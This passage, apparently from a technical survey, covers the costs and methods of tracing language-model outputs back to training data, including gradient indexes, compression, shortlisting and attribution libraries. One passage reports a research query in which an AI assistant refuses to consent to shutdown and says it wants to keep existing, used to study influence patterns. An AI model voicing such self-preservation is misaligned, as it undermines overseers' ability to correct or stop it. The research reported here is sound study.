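The encoder also works for models whose results it wasn't trained on. Sun and colleagues used the version trained on results from the 0.5-billion-parameter model to predict the results of fine-tuning models with up to 7 billion parameters, and it roughly matched the best gradient-based methods. This makes the encoder reusable, but it also limits what we can learn from a score about any one model, because AirRep gives the same ranking for all of them. It must therefore have learned which examples tend to help language models in general.

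### When the training pays off

Producing the 10,000 fine-tuned models took about 20 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and training the encoder took another five, for a total of about 200 GPU-hours before AirRep could score any documents. Once trained, AirRep encodes examples nearly 100 times as fast as gradient-based methods.

Sun and colleagues put the break-even point at about 475,000 examples, where AirRep and LoGra each need 5.6 GPU-hours in total. In 24 GPU-hours, AirRep could process over 100 million examples and LoGra about 2 million. These figures are for a smaller AirRep, trained on about 100,000 examples, which was just good enough to beat a LoGra with 1,152 numbers per example and an average LDS of 13.78. If LoGra ran at the same speed, the full AirRep would break even at roughly 17 million examples. A developer who reuses an existing encoder doesn't need to train one.

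All of these results are for fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning a small model on 1,000 examples takes little compute, so Sun and colleagues could repeat it thousands of times. The same approach isn't available for pretraining, because a single web page has a tiny effect on a model trained on billions of others. Sun and colleagues list pretraining as future work.

Influcoder, a method by Kachler and colleagues, avoids the repeated fine-tuning by training a small encoder to match the cosine similarities of LoRA gradients, which it computes for a sample of examples. It therefore does use the model being explained. In the toxicity test, it scored 0.646, close to *LESS*, while the same encoder without this training scored 0.544. But it can only be as faithful as the gradient scores it is trained to match, which omit the inverse Hessian. Its accuracy also drops sharply on data unlike its training sample,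 a serious limitation for a web corpus that covers almost every subject.

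## What it costs to score a whole corpus

AirRep learned from samples of 100,000 fine-tuning examples. English C4, which Chang and colleagues used to train their 8-billion-parameter model, has 365 million documents and 160 billion tokens, or about 440 tokens per document. To search all of it, a gradient-based method has to compute a gradient for every document, either store that gradient or recompute it later, and compare it with each query's gradient.

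### Computing the gradients

For each token, the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about two operations per parameter: a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about four, because each layer needs one gradient for its own weights and another to pass back to the layer before it. The total is therefore

6 × 8 billion parameters × 160 billion tokens ≈ 7.7 × 10²¹ operations

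Computing every document's gradient at one checkpoint takes the same amount of computation as one training pass over the corpus. Chang and colleagues trained their model for two passes, so computing the gradients would take about half as much computation as training did.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 7-billion-parameter version trained at 7,700 tokens per second on each GPU, and the paper prices an H100 GPU-hour at $2. From these figures, we can estimate that an 8-billion-parameter model would process about 6,700 tokens per second, so a pass over C4 would take 6,600 GPU-hours and cost about $13,000. A thousand GPUs could finish it in under seven hours.

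One pass is affordable for a company or a well-funded laboratory, but some methods need many. TracInCP with ten checkpoints needs ten passes, which take five times the computation of the original training run. If the developer stores nothing, each new query needs its own pass, and a thousand queries arriving one at a time would cost $13 million.

A developer who has all the queries in advance can compare each document's gradient with every query's gradient, then discard the document's. But each query gradient is as long as a document gradient and takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so a thousand would need 16 terabytes of fast memory. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* compresses the query gradients for this reason, as Li, Le and colleagues (2026) note in *LoRIF*, a paper on making stored gradients smaller.

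Embeddings take less computation than gradients because they don't require a backward pass. Taking hidden states from the 8-billion-parameter model itself saves two thirds of the operations. GTE-Small, a separate encoder with 30 million parameters, saves far more. It would need about 10¹⁹ operations to embed C4, 800 times fewer than the gradients.

Some researchers score only a sample. Sindlinger and colleagues found that a full search required too much computation even for models the size of GPT-2, so they drew 5 million sentences from the training data. For queries about facts, they then added the training text relevant to each fact. This works in an experiment where the researchers know which texts should matter, but someone tracing an unexpected output doesn't know that. A random sample of 5 million documents from C4 has only a 1.4% chance of including a given page about Marie Curie.

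### Why batches do not help

The $13,000 estimate assumes that attribution runs as fast as training. But attribution needs a separate gradient for each document, and training computes only one for each batch of documents (1,024 sequences in Chang and colleagues' case).

For a linear layer, the batch's gradient combines each token's input vector a with its output gradient g, the same two vectors that K-FAC uses:

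gradient = Σ g aᵀ, over all tokens in the batch

A GPU computes the sum of the document gradients in a batch with a single matrix multiplication, which is why batches are fast. The multiplication doesn't produce a separate gradient for each document, and the individual gradients can't be recovered from the sum.

Suppose a query's gradient is (1, 0) and a batch of two documents has the summed gradient (1, 1). The documents' gradients could be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with scores of 1 and 0. They could also be (3, −1) and (−2, 2), with scores of 3 and −2. The batch's total score is 1 in both cases, but in the second case one document is a strong proponent and the other an opponent.

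The simplest solution is to process one document at a time. The number of operations stays the same, but GPUs work less efficiently on small inputs, and 440 tokens is far fewer than the 2 million in one of Chang and colleagues' training batches. Keeping the gradients of several documents separate within a batch takes a lot of memory. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) puts a single document's gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model at 32 gigabytes, using four bytes per number. Five such gradients would not fit on an H200 GPU, which has 141 gigabytes of memory.

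*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that intercepts the calculation before the sum. It attaches hooks, small functions that run during the backward pass, to a model's layers. The hooks save the vectors a and g for every token, so the library can match them to the document they came from. It can then build a document's exact gradient, or compute the dot product of two gradients without building either one, by adding up (a · a′)(g · g′) over every pair of tokens, one from each text.

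The saved vectors often take up less space than the gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a 440-token document has 3.6 million numbers in its vectors and 16.8 million in its gradient. At this layer size, the vectors are smaller for any document under 2,048 tokens. But the number of token pairs is the product of the two texts' lengths, so building the gradients is faster for long texts or many comparisons. The library estimates the number of operations for each layer and uses the faster method.

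Attribution takes much less computation if the query is known before training. *DAiSy* (2026), a method for selecting pretraining data, compares each document's gradient with that of a set of target documents during the training backward pass. The comparisons add 5.0% to training computation, and updating the target gradient every 200 steps adds about 0.6%. The method doesn't need to store document gradients, but it cannot be used for queries chosen after training.

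### Storing the gradients

For a fixed model, a document's gradient does not depend on the query. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) gives this as the reason to store gradients, because later queries then need no new backward passes over the training data.

Storing them in full is out of the question. At two bytes per number, each gradient takes up 16 gigabytes, and C4 would need

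16 gigabytes × 365 million documents ≈ 5.8 exabytes

An exabyte is a million terabytes. The text of C4 takes up 0.64 terabytes at four bytes per token, so the gradients would be about 9 million times as large as the text.

Saving the vectors a and g instead does not solve the problem. Given the dimensions of Chang and colleagues' model, they come to about 2.4 million numbers per token, or roughly 0.8 exabytes for the corpus.

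TrackStar therefore compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers as soon as it has computed it. At four bytes each, the index takes up

65,536 × 4 bytes × 365 million documents ≈ 96 terabytes

Chang and colleagues report this amount as 87 terabytes, counting a terabyte as 2⁴⁰ bytes. Memory limits kept them from using longer vectors, although the results for their largest model were still improving with length.

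Compressing a gradient can itself take a lot of computation. Multiplying a gradient with 8 billion entries by an ordinary random matrix with 65,536 rows takes about 10¹⁵ operations, 50 times as many as computing the gradient of an average C4 document. TrackStar avoids most of this work by using a projection with a simpler structure.

Here is how the options compare for C4:

| What the index holds | Size per document | Size for C4 |
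|---|---|---|
| The text, at four bytes per token | 1.8 kilobytes | 0.64 terabytes |
| An embedding of 768 numbers | 3.1 kilobytes | 1.1 terabytes |
| A compressed gradient of 65,536 numbers | 262 kilobytes | 96 terabytes |
| A full gradient, at two bytes per number | 16 gigabytes | 5.8 million terabytes |

The compressed gradients take up 150 times as much space as the text. The embeddings take up less than twice as much space as the text, and an index of that size fits on one large disk.

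### Reading the index

Once the index exists, scoring a query takes one dot product per document. For C4, that is 365 million × 65,536 multiplications and about as many additions, or 4.8 × 10¹³ operations. A single GPU running at the speed of Olmo 3's training takes about 0.15 seconds to do them.

TrackStar compares each query with every document, so it has to read its entire index into the GPU. At 10 gigabytes per second, reading its 96-terabyte index takes 2.7 hours, while reading the 1.1-terabyte embedding index takes less than two minutes.

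Li, Le and colleagues measured this bottleneck on a small scale, using LoGra to search 233,000 training examples for the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Scoring a batch of queries took 211 seconds, and loading the stored gradients took up 96% of that time. The index held about 617 gigabytes, so the system read roughly 3 gigabytes per second. At that rate, reading TrackStar's index for C4 would take almost nine hours.

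There are two easy ways to reduce the wait. One is to split the index across machines. A hundred machines that each read one hundredth of it at 10 gigabytes per second finish in about a minute and a half. The other is to answer many queries in one pass over the index. Comparing all 5,415 of Chang and colleagues' factual queries with C4 would take one GPU around 14 minutes of arithmetic, much less than the 2.7 hours of reading, so answering the whole set takes little longer than answering one query. This makes a gradient index better suited to large batches of queries than to a service that must respond to each user within seconds.

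### One-off and repeated costs

An index makes the gradient pass a one-off expense. In the GPT-2 experiment, Li, Le and colleagues compared LoGra with EK-FAC, which keeps statistics about curvature but computes the documents' gradients again for every batch of queries:

| Method | What it stores for each document | Preparation | Each batch of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | nothing | 7 hours | 20 hours |
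| LoGra | a compressed gradient | 37 minutes | 211 seconds |
| RepSim | a hidden state | not reported | 0.15 seconds |

For ten batches, EK-FAC would need 207 hours and LoGra a little over one. EK-FAC, which works with uncompressed gradients, was somewhat more accurate, with a linear datamodeling score of 0.39 against 0.31 for LoGra. RepSim was by far the fastest but scored only 0.01.

The gap between preparation time and query time is wider for larger models. With the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, LoGra took 68 hours to prepare its index, nearly all spent computing and storing gradients. It then scored 1,000 queries in 13 minutes. At the same rate, indexing C4's 365 million documents on that hardware would take over 15 months if the texts were of similar length. Li, Le and colleagues shortened long sequences to save time, and name the gradient pass as a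 remaining limitation of their own method. They have not tested the method on a full pretraining corpus.

The one-off work of building a gradient index has to be repeated for each checkpoint. An index built from the final parameters can't be used for the earlier checkpoints in TracIn, so ten checkpoints would need ten indexes, or 960 terabytes for C4. Fine-tuning also changes the model's gradients, so the old index no longer describes the new model exactly. Liu and colleagues' library therefore reuses stored gradients for a new query or method only if they come from the checkpoints it requires. An embedding index from an external encoder can be reused across checkpoints and after fine-tuning.

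Computing a gradient for every document in a large corpus is expensive but possible if each gradient is computed once and only a compressed version is kept. Chang and colleagues have done this for all of C4. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces losses of safety back to training data, calls it infeasible to compute and store a full gradient for every document at the scale of large language models. This is true of storage, because the raw gradients for a single attribution index would take up 5.8 exabytes. Hardly anyone can pay to recompute the gradients for each query, either.

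### A corpus of six trillion tokens

C4 is small by current standards. Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus has 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents. The same arithmetic for its 7-billion-parameter model gives:

| | 8-billion-parameter model, C4 | Olmo 3 7B | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 160 billion | 5.93 trillion | 37 times |
| Documents | 365 million | 3.87 billion | 11 times |
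| Operations for one gradient pass | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 32 times |
| GPU-hours at training speed | 6,600 | 214,000 | 32 times |
| Price at $2 per GPU-hour | $13,000 | $430,000 | 32 times |
| Full gradients | 5.8 exabytes | 54 exabytes | 9 times |
| Compressed index | 96 terabytes | 1,014 terabytes | 11 times |
| Embedding index, 768 numbers each | 1.1 terabytes | 11.9 terabytes | 11 times |
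| Reading the compressed index at 10 GB/s | 2.7 hours | 28 hours | 11 times |

For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which trained on 5.5 trillion tokens at 1,960 tokens per second per GPU, a pass would take 780,000 GPU-hours and cost about $1.6 million. Choe and colleagues similarly remark that computing gradients for all of a large language model's training data often costs more than $1 million. All these prices assume that the pass runs at training speed without interruptions. Olmo 3's main pretraining run used about 977,000 GPU-hours, including restarts after crashes.

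The index grows more slowly than the computation because it holds one vector per document, regardless of length. Olmo 3's documents average about 1,530 tokens, 3.5 times as many as C4's. Splitting them into pieces as short as C4's documents would increase the index to about 3,500 terabytes, which would take four days to read at 10 gigabytes per second. Longer documents save space, but users then have to search more text to find the relevant passage in a high-scoring document.

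The text takes up 23.7 terabytes at four bytes per token, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). The compressed gradient index would be 43 times as large, and the embedding index would be half the size of the text.

### What an outsider needs

Besides money and disk space, a researcher needs the model's parameters and the documents it trained on to compute the gradients. TracIn also requires intermediate checkpoints and the learning rates. TrackStar's correction uses the optimizer's running average of squared gradients, which developers often leave out when they publish a model. A researcher could estimate these averages from a sample of documents, but this takes some extra computation and matches the original run less exactly.

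Outsiders don't have the training corpus of closed models such as Claude and GPT, or the parameters needed to compute the gradient of a query. With an open-weight model, a researcher can calculate how training on a given page would affect the model, but usually can't find out whether the page was in its corpus.

Outsiders can therefore do full attribution only for models whose developers also release the training data. Ettinger and colleagues list Marin, Apertus and Olmo as examples. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute published the training data, code and logs, and all the intermediate checkpoints. But the published pretraining data is a reconstruction of what the training runs sampled. Outsiders can also search a released corpus for supporting documents using BM25 or an external embedding model, without the language model's parameters.

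## Ways to make the search cheaper

Most shortcuts reduce only part of the work of a gradient search, which involves computing the gradients, storing them and reading them back. Compression, for instance, shrinks the index and speeds up reading, but the developer still has to run the whole corpus through the model once.

### Random projection

Random projection replaces a long vector with a short one whose entries are random combinations of the original entries. To compute one combination, a program gives each entry a random plus or minus sign and adds up the results. If it uses the same signs s for two vectors x and y, the product of the two sums is

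(Σ sᵢxᵢ)(Σ sⱼyⱼ) = Σ xᵢyᵢ + Σ sᵢsⱼxᵢyⱼ, where the last sum covers i ≠ j

The first term on the right is the dot product. Every term in the last sum is as likely to be positive as negative, so these terms average to zero. For x = (3, 1, 0, 2) and y = (2, 0, 1, 1), the dot product is 8. One choice of signs gives a product of 0 and another gives 24, but the average over all 16 choices is 8. A projection to k numbers uses k sets of signs and averages the k products.

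For two nearly perpendicular vectors of length one, the typical error is about 1/√k, however long the original vectors were. Halving the error therefore takes four times the storage. Errors matter more in a large corpus because a search picks out the highest scores. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest among C4's 365 million documents is nearly six times the typical one:

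| Numbers per document | Typical error | Largest error in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.18 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.09 |
| 65,536 | 0.004 | 0.02 |

If each gradient is compressed to 1,024 numbers, a document whose true cosine similarity to the query is 0.1 could rank below unrelated documents. TrackStar compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers.

This reasoning covers plain dot products but not influence functions. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) points out that influence depends on the inverse of a curvature matrix, which a projection can distort even when it preserves lengths and angles. Suppose a model has two parameters with curvatures 10 and 0.1, and the query and the document both have the gradient (0, 1). The influence score is 1/0.1 = 10. If a projection compresses each gradient to one number by adding its entries, the dot product is still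 1. But the projection also mixes the low-curvature direction with the high-curvature one, so the compressed curvature is 10 + 0.1 = 10.1 and the score falls to about 0.1.

Choe and colleagues partly defend projection on the grounds that damping already shrinks the contribution of low-curvature directions. Damping multiplies the contribution of a direction with curvature σ by σ/(σ + λ), so with λ = 0.1, a direction of curvature 10 keeps 99% of its contribution and one of curvature 0.01 keeps 9%. Projecting onto the directions of highest curvature would have a similar effect, but would remove the other directions entirely. When Choe and colleagues used K-FAC to choose directions this way, the method beat random projection on two image datasets. It did worse on GPT-2, possibly because their version of K-FAC did not suit that architecture, so they used random projection for large models.

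### Projecting inputs and errors separately

Ordinary random projection itself needs too much memory for a large model. Compressing a gradient with 8 billion entries to about 4,000 numbers would require a random matrix of 128 terabytes. LoGra, which Choe and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2025, needs about 1 gigabyte.

A linear layer's gradient is Σ gaᵀ, summed over tokens, where a is the input vector and g the output gradient, or error vector. LoGra shortens a with one small random matrix, Pᵢ, and g with another, Pₒ, before multiplying them:

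Σ (Pₒg)(Pᵢa)ᵀ = Pₒ (Σ gaᵀ) Pᵢᵀ

The right-hand side compresses the full gradient by multiplying it by a matrix on each side, and the left-hand side gives the same result without building the full gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs whose gradient is compressed to a 64 × 64 matrix, Pᵢ and Pₒ together contain about 524,000 numbers, whereas a single matrix that compressed the full gradient to the same size would contain about 69 billion.

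The method is easy to add to an existing model. Choe and colleagues attach a side path to each layer, where Pᵢ shortens the input, a small matrix of zeros multiplies it, and Pₒ expands the result. Because the matrix is all zeros, the side path doesn't change the model's predictions, and the gradient for this matrix equals the compressed gradient.

Two small matrices contain less randomness than one large one, so the two-sided projection estimates some dot products less accurately. Suppose two tokens have the same input vector but perpendicular error vectors, all of length one. The true dot product of their gradients is zero. An ordinary projection to 4,096 numbers is typically off by 1/64, but the two-sided version is off by about 1/8, because the tokens differ only in the 64 numbers on the output side.

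Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on Llama3-8B-Instruct with a billion tokens of web text and one A100 GPU. Once the compressed gradients were stored on disk, LoGra scored 79,000 query-document pairs per second. EK-FAC, which recomputes the documents' gradients for each batch of queries, scored 12 pairs per second. The paper's headline figure of a 6,500-fold increase in throughput compares these two speeds, but leaves out the time needed to build the index of compressed gradients. At the reported speed of 4,696 tokens per second, building it takes about 59 hours. Scoring 256 queries then takes under two hours, against 11,300 hours for EK-FAC. With indexing included, LoGra is therefore about 185 times faster for a single batch of queries, and its advantage grows with every batch that reuses the index.

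The index took up 3.5 terabytes. Choe and colleagues quote prices of $0.03 an hour for a terabyte of storage and $4 an hour for an A100. At those prices, storing the index for a month would cost about $76, and EK-FAC's 11,300 A100 hours would cost about $45,000.

### Storing low-rank factors

LoRIF, by Li, Le and colleagues, compresses LoGra's output further. LoGra's compressed gradient for one layer is a matrix of, say, 64 × 64 numbers. LoRIF approximates this matrix as the product of a column and a row of 64 numbers each, so it stores 128 numbers instead of 4,096. The approximation works well when a single pattern dominates the matrix, which is often roughly true of a document's gradient.

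The approximation can lose the part of a document that matters. Suppose a page is mostly about radium and mentions Curie's birthplace once, and that in some layer the two topics add these matrices to its gradient:

radium: (3, 0; 0, 0)  birthplace: (0, 0; 0, 1)

The best single column and row reproduce the radium part exactly but drop the birthplace part, so a query whose gradient matches the birthplace part gets a score of 0 from this layer instead of 1. Storing more columns and rows would keep both parts. But Li, Le and colleagues found that, for a given amount of disk space, storing one pair and starting from a longer projection worked better.

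Longer projections create another problem, because the matrix that corrects for curvature grows with the square of their length. For 150,000 numbers per layer it takes up 90 gigabytes. LoRIF keeps only the r directions v₁ … vᵣ in which the documents' gradients are largest. If sⱼ² is the total squared size of the gradients along vⱼ, the score is

(1/λ) [ g_q · g_d − Σⱼ sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + λ) × (vⱼ · g_q)(vⱼ · g_d) ]

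The curvature correction subtracts most of the contribution from directions that many documents share and leaves the other directions unchanged. Attribution on GPT-2 was much less accurate without such a correction. LoGra's compressed gradients had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.31 with one and 0.06 without.

The table compares LoRIF with LoGra on three models. The accuracy figures for GPT-2 are LDS values, and those for the larger models are tail-patch scores in percentage points, so they are comparable only within a model.

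| Model | Method | Index | Time to score the queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | LoGra | 154 GB | 56 s | 0.21 |
| | LoRIF | 18 GB | 26 s | 0.21 |
| | LoGra | 617 GB | 211 s | 0.31 |
| | LoRIF | 549 GB | 287 s | 0.34 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | LoGra | 1,759 GB | 782 s | 0.55 |
| | LoRIF | 87 GB | 36 s | 0.50 |
| | LoRIF | 695 GB | 470 s | 0.99 |
| Apertus, 70 billion | LoGra | 1,949 GB | 1,088 s | 0.18 |
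| | LoRIF | 358 GB | 223 s | 0.26 |
| | LoRIF | 1,433 GB | 844 s | 0.39 |

LoRIF saves the most at moderate accuracy. To beat LoGra's best result on GPT-2, it needed almost as much space and more time. On the larger models, it did better than LoGra with fewer resources, but this result rests on the tail-patch score and wasn't checked by retraining. These tests also used fine-tuning data, with 2.2 million examples for Olmo and 3.8 million for Apertus. At the smallest Olmo setting, each example takes about 39 kilobytes. At that size, an index of C4 would need 14 terabytes instead of TrackStar's 96, and a machine reading 10 gigabytes per second could read it in 24 minutes.

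A cruder form of compression keeps only a random selection of the gradient's entries. Liu and colleagues use it for methods that follow the Adam optimizer, because Adam rescales each entry separately and a random projection would mix the entries before that rescaling could be applied. In their tests on three models, keeping 8,192 entries per layer gave more accurate scores than keeping 512 but took two to three times as long.

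### Shortlisting documents

A developer can avoid most of the gradient computation by using a fast search method to pick candidates and computing gradients only for those. If there are 10,000 candidates, each as long as the average C4 document, the 8-billion-parameter model processes 4.4 million tokens, which takes one GPU about 11 minutes and costs less than 40 cents.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues used such a shortlist in some of the experiments in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They ranked the training sequences with a version of TF-IDF close to BM25 and computed influence scores for the top 10,000. They warn that this biases the results considerably. If two queries have different influential documents, the model may have learned the two answers from different sources, or the TF-IDF search may have returned different candidates.

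The shortlist also limits what the search can find. If it contains only six of the ten most influential documents, no gradient method can recover the other four. The missing documents are likely to share few words with the query. For example, BM25 scores the page about the discoverer of radium from the Polish capital close to zero, so that page would not make the shortlist, no matter how much the model learned from it.

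Shortlisting by embeddings would handle this paraphrase better, but it still relies on influential documents resembling the query, as measured by the encoder. A document from which the model learned a general pattern, such as how biographies give birthplaces, could be missing from both kinds of shortlist.

### Influence functions at 52 billion parameters

To avoid this bias, Grosse and colleagues also searched unfiltered data. Before their work, the largest model anyone had applied influence functions to was an image model with 300 million parameters. They used EK-FAC on four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and scored at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens for most queries.

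They made this practical with query batching, in which many queries share one pass over the documents. To fit the queries' gradients in memory, they stored each layer's query gradient as 32 columns and 32 rows, much as LoRIF stores each document gradient as one column and one row. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, this takes 1/64 of the space of the full gradient. The scores barely changed, and hundreds of queries could fit in memory at once. Queries that arrive later still need a new pass over the documents.

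The clearest pattern was that influence became more abstract as models grew. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top sequences shared phrases with this answer but had little to do with it. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution, and another was about a coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, asks why the crew has to leave. Another described a man close to death in a desert. Both shared the query's theme but few of its words.

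Word-based shortlists are riskier for large models because their most influential documents may resemble the query least. When Grosse and colleagues used a TF-IDF shortlist for the shutdown query, the top result for the largest model was a comic dialogue between the organs of a chronically ill person. The dialogue fits the theme of carrying on, but the spaceship and desert scenes came from the unfiltered search.

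The large models were still sensitive to word order. A training sequence had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. So "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" should help the model complete "Marie Curie was born in", but "Warsaw was the birthplace of Marie Curie" should help very little. BM25 ignores word order, so it would rank the two sentences about equally.

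Influence was also spread across many sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. For the eight queries whose scores Grosse and colleagues plotted, no single sequence was estimated to raise the log-probability of the completion by as much as 1. They conclude that the model had learned these completions from many documents rather than repeating a few.

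These findings concern estimated influence. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the proximal Bregman response function, not retraining, and computed gradients only for the models' multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters. They identified the pattern of abstraction by reading lists of top sequences, not by measuring a score.

### Searching a sample

The 10 million sequences were only a fraction of the pretraining data. To judge whether this was enough, Grosse and colleagues estimated how many random sequences they would have to scan to find ten as influential as the top ten from the TF-IDF shortlist. The estimate was about 5 million for most queries.

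A sample of that size can show what kinds of documents influence an answer, but it will usually miss the most influential ones. The highest scores followed a power law: the share of documents scoring above x was proportional to x⁻ᵇ. If a sample contains a fraction p of the corpus, its best document typically scores about p^(1/b) times as high as the best in the whole corpus. For three queries, including the one about shutdown, the fitted distribution had an infinite standard deviation, so b was at most 2. A sample of 10 million documents is 2.7% of C4, and its best document would have about a sixth of the influence of the best document overall if b = 2, and less if b is smaller.

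This problem was more extreme for Choe and colleagues, who searched a billion tokens of web text for documents that had influenced Llama 3, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. They also had to assume that most of the text they searched was in its training data. Some of the top results had no visible connection to the query, possibly because the searched text lacked the relevant training documents, the model's outputs were incoherent, or people can't recognize some kinds of influence.

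### Approximate nearest-neighbour search

A program can search an existing index without reading all of it. A common technique groups the stored vectors into clusters in advance. The program then compares the query with the centre of each cluster and searches only the closest clusters. If TrackStar's index of C4 had 20,000 equal clusters and the program searched 100 of them, it would read 0.5% of the index, which would take 48 seconds instead of 2.7 hours.

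*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi et al., 2026) describes an attribution library that supports such searches through FAISS, an open-source package. But the program misses any high-scoring document in a cluster it skips. This could happen often with gradients, since those of most pairs of documents are nearly perpendicular and do not form tight clusters. The stored vectors must also include the curvature correction, or the program will look in the wrong clusters. To find opponents, it has to search again with the query's gradient negated.

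### Smaller models and fewer layers

A gradient pass takes computation proportional to the number of parameters, so an 800-million-parameter model could score C4 with a tenth of the computation an 8-billion-parameter model needs, but the scores would describe the smaller model. The shutdown example suggests that a small proxy would return documents that share the query's phrases when the large model had learned from documents that share its theme. Grosse and colleagues had the same difficulty, because many of their queries came from an AI assistant larger than any of the four models they studied, and they were unsure how far their conclusions applied to it.

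The evidence from fine-tuning is mixed on whether a smaller model can stand in for a larger one. AirRep's encoder was trained using a model with half a billion parameters and still predicted retraining results for models with up to 7 billion. However, *Follow the Gradient* reports that computing gradients with a smaller model reduced their quality too much. It judged quality by whether a maths problem's similarity to the nearest training example predicted that the model would newly solve it after training.

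That paper instead computes gradients for only the last four blocks of layers, using a simplified version of LoRIF without the curvature correction. The forward pass still runs through the whole model, but the backward pass can stop after four blocks, which saves memory and allows larger batches. This version processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. On the maths test, four blocks gave an area under the curve of 0.684, where 0.5 is chance. Two blocks gave 0.65, and six or eight added little.

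A score of 0.684 is modest, and the method is only used to choose which examples to remove from a dataset. Leaving out most of the layers is riskier when tracing a single output. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was, on average, spread about evenly across the layers. The upper and lower layers responded more to specific words, while the middle layers held the most abstract patterns.

### Training on the query instead

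A different approach changes the model and watches what happens to the documents. If the model takes one small gradient step on the query, with step size η, the loss on document d changes by approximately

L(d, new parameters) − L(d, old parameters) ≈ −η ∇L(q) · ∇L(d)

This is the same dot product as in TracIn, because swapping the training text and the test text doesn't change it. The program therefore needs only each document's loss before and after the step, not its gradient. Computing a loss takes a forward pass, which is a third of the work of computing a gradient, and gives one number per document to store.

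Isonuma and Titov use this idea in UnTrac-Inv, which unlearns the test examples by taking several steps that raise the model's loss on them, then measures how much the loss on each training dataset rises. Their other method, UnTrac, unlearns each training dataset in turn and measures the test loss. Applied to single documents in C4, UnTrac would need 365 million unlearning runs, while UnTrac-Inv would need one.

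UnTrac ranked the most important of four datasets first in both experiments where TracIn ranked it second. UnTrac-Inv separated the relevant datasets from the irrelevant ones in both experiments, but in one it put the top two in the wrong order by a small margin. It is also fairly sensitive to the learning rate and the number of steps, which a developer can't easily tune because tuning them requires already knowing the true influences.

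Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trace individual passages with a method called DABGO. They make two copies of the model, train one on the generated text for ten steps, and make the other unlearn it for ten steps. A document's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies. Moving in both directions probably helps because it cancels part of the error. If the two copies are at θ + δ and θ − δ, then

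L(d, θ + δ) − L(d, θ − δ) ≈ 2δ · ∇L(d)

The terms with δ² are the same in both losses and drop out, leaving only smaller errors.

They tested DABGO on small GPT-2-style models, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and one on 2 million tokens of literature. Their measure is how much one training step on the top documents changes the probability of the generated text, in either direction. For the top ten documents, the average changes were:

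| Method | Wikipedia | Literature |
|---|---|---|
| DABGO | 78% | 355% |
| BM25 | 57% | 103% |
| Gecko, an embedding model | 30% | 216% |
| TrackStar, without its query-specific correction | 9% | 56% |
| Random documents | 9% | 50% |

On Wikipedia, unlearning alone gave 59%, so the second copy helped. BM25 was better than DABGO at choosing a single document (159% against 134%). DABGO and the measure both ignore the direction of a change, so a high-ranking document may have made the output less likely. The developer can distinguish proponents from opponents only by keeping the sign.

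Reversed attribution costs less than a gradient pass for a single query, but the cost grows with each query because every query produces a differently altered model that has to process the whole corpus. For C4 and the 8-billion-parameter model, one forward pass would take about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost $4,400. UnTrac-Inv needs one pass for the original losses, which it can store, and another for each query. DABGO needs two passes per query, or $8,800. A gradient pass costs about $13,000 but can serve every later query if the developer stores the compressed gradients. Excluding storage, DABGO is more expensive than the gradient pass from the second query on. UnTrac-Inv costs about the same as the gradient pass for two queries and more from the third on. Berdoz and colleagues call their two passes impractical for models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

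### Software

Bergson, the library by Quirke and colleagues, lets developers either store gradients or score each document as it is processed. The second option saves only the scores, so it needs little disk space and no compression. For 1,000 queries on C4, the scores would take about 1.5 terabytes. The developer has to supply the queries in advance, as with query batching.

The library also contains the first open-source versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar, which allowed Quirke and colleagues to compare them on the same task. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times on subsets. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. Only TrackStar used compressed gradients, with 1,024 numbers for each part of the model, though it also differs from EK-FAC in its curvature correction.

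dattri-LLM, which Liu and colleagues released in September 2026, concentrates on speed. On average, it processed 3.2 times as many sequences per second as the fastest competing library. The table shows sequences per second for EK-FAC on Qwen models with four H200 GPUs. LogIX is the software that accompanies LoGra, and Kronfluence is a library for K-FAC and EK-FAC. A dash means that the library could not complete the run.

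| Parameters | dattri-LLM | LogIX | Kronfluence | Bergson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 337 | 50 | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| 3 billion | 116 | 26 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 14 billion | 39 | 12 | – | – |
| 32 billion | 16 | 6.9 | – | – |
| 110 billion | 5.6 | – | – | – |

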